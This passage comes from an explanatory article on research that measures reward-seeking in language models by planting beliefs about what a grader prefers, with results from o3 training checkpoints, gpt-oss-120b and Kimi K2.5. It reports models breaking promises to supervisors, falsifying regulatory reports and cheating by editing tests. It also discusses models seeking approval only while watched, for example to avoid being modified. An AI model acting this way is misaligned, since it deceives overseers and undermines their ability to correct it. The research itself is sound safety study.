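Δ = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions) − logit R(grader prefers loops)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means that behaviour follows the grader more than the users. Logarithms of odds make results comparable when a model already makes one choice almost always. The team also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictional European regulation that served as a control.

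To check the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three. On three other kinds of task, it ranked the grader slightly above users even for the version trained to please users. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader.

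They then tested four checkpoints, saved from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding choices and both directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average shift towards the grader grew during training, whichever authority opposed it. The differences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The shift grew clearly on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on tasks with ethical dilemmas and on longer programming exercises.

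Another experiment compared an early and a late checkpoint on honesty. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
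|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | About 0.75 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | About 4.2 |

A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The column for a grader that rewards honesty comes close to Turner's test. There the late checkpoint believed that the leadership wanted the task done and that the grader would reward honesty. It usually kept its promise, giving up task completion for something it expected the grader to reward. The 87% figure is less informative on this point, because breaking the promise both completed the task and was what the grader rewarded, and the model broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

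Højmark and colleagues also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding problems. On short Python tasks with comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheats. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests. Redwood's researchers already had the independent impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed its training more thoroughly.

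### What the belief test cannot separate

The test can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for instance to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Both act on their beliefs about the grader while a grader is present. They may behave differently once oversight ends, because a model that sought approval as a means no longer has a reason to seek it.

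The measure also combines what a model recalls with how it weighs conflicting preferences. A model that recalls facts about graders more readily could show a large Δ without choosing the grader's preference over a conflicting one. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership likes double ones. In other transcripts, the model recalls both preferences and sides with the grader. The researchers examined several alternative explanations for the trend, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and found none that accounted for it.

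A result near zero is also hard to interpret. The team had to adjust the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the planted beliefs during complicated tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks.

If the growth continues, ordinary safety training may become less effective, because a reward-seeking model penalised for misbehaviour may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that safety training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

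### Other motives that fit training equally well

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of "fit" motives, meaning motives that lead to behaviour that training selects. Several simple motives could be about as fit as possible. In ordinary training, a good answer gets a high score from the grader, the score becomes a reward, the reward changes the model's parameters, and the designers release the version that performs best. A model could aim at any of these steps and behave the same way.

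The motives lead to different behaviour when one step in the chain no longer leads to the next. Suppose a model learns that the grader will score its answer but the designers will discard the score. A model that wants high scores still tries to please the grader. One that wants to reinforce its current behaviour has no reason to, and one that wants to be released would care about the score only if the designers look at it when choosing a version. The belief test does not separate these motives, because a belief about what the grader rewards normally changes what a model expects at every later step.

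Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that reward-seeking motives will arise, partly because inoculation prompting can let better motives earn nearly as much reward. Suppose a model that follows its instructions earns 0.8 on tasks with faulty tests because it refuses to cheat, while a reward-seeking model cheats and earns 1. If the prompt permits cheating, the instruction-following model can cheat too and earn 1. Training then no longer favours reward-seeking on those tasks, and the starting policy has more influence on the model's final motive.
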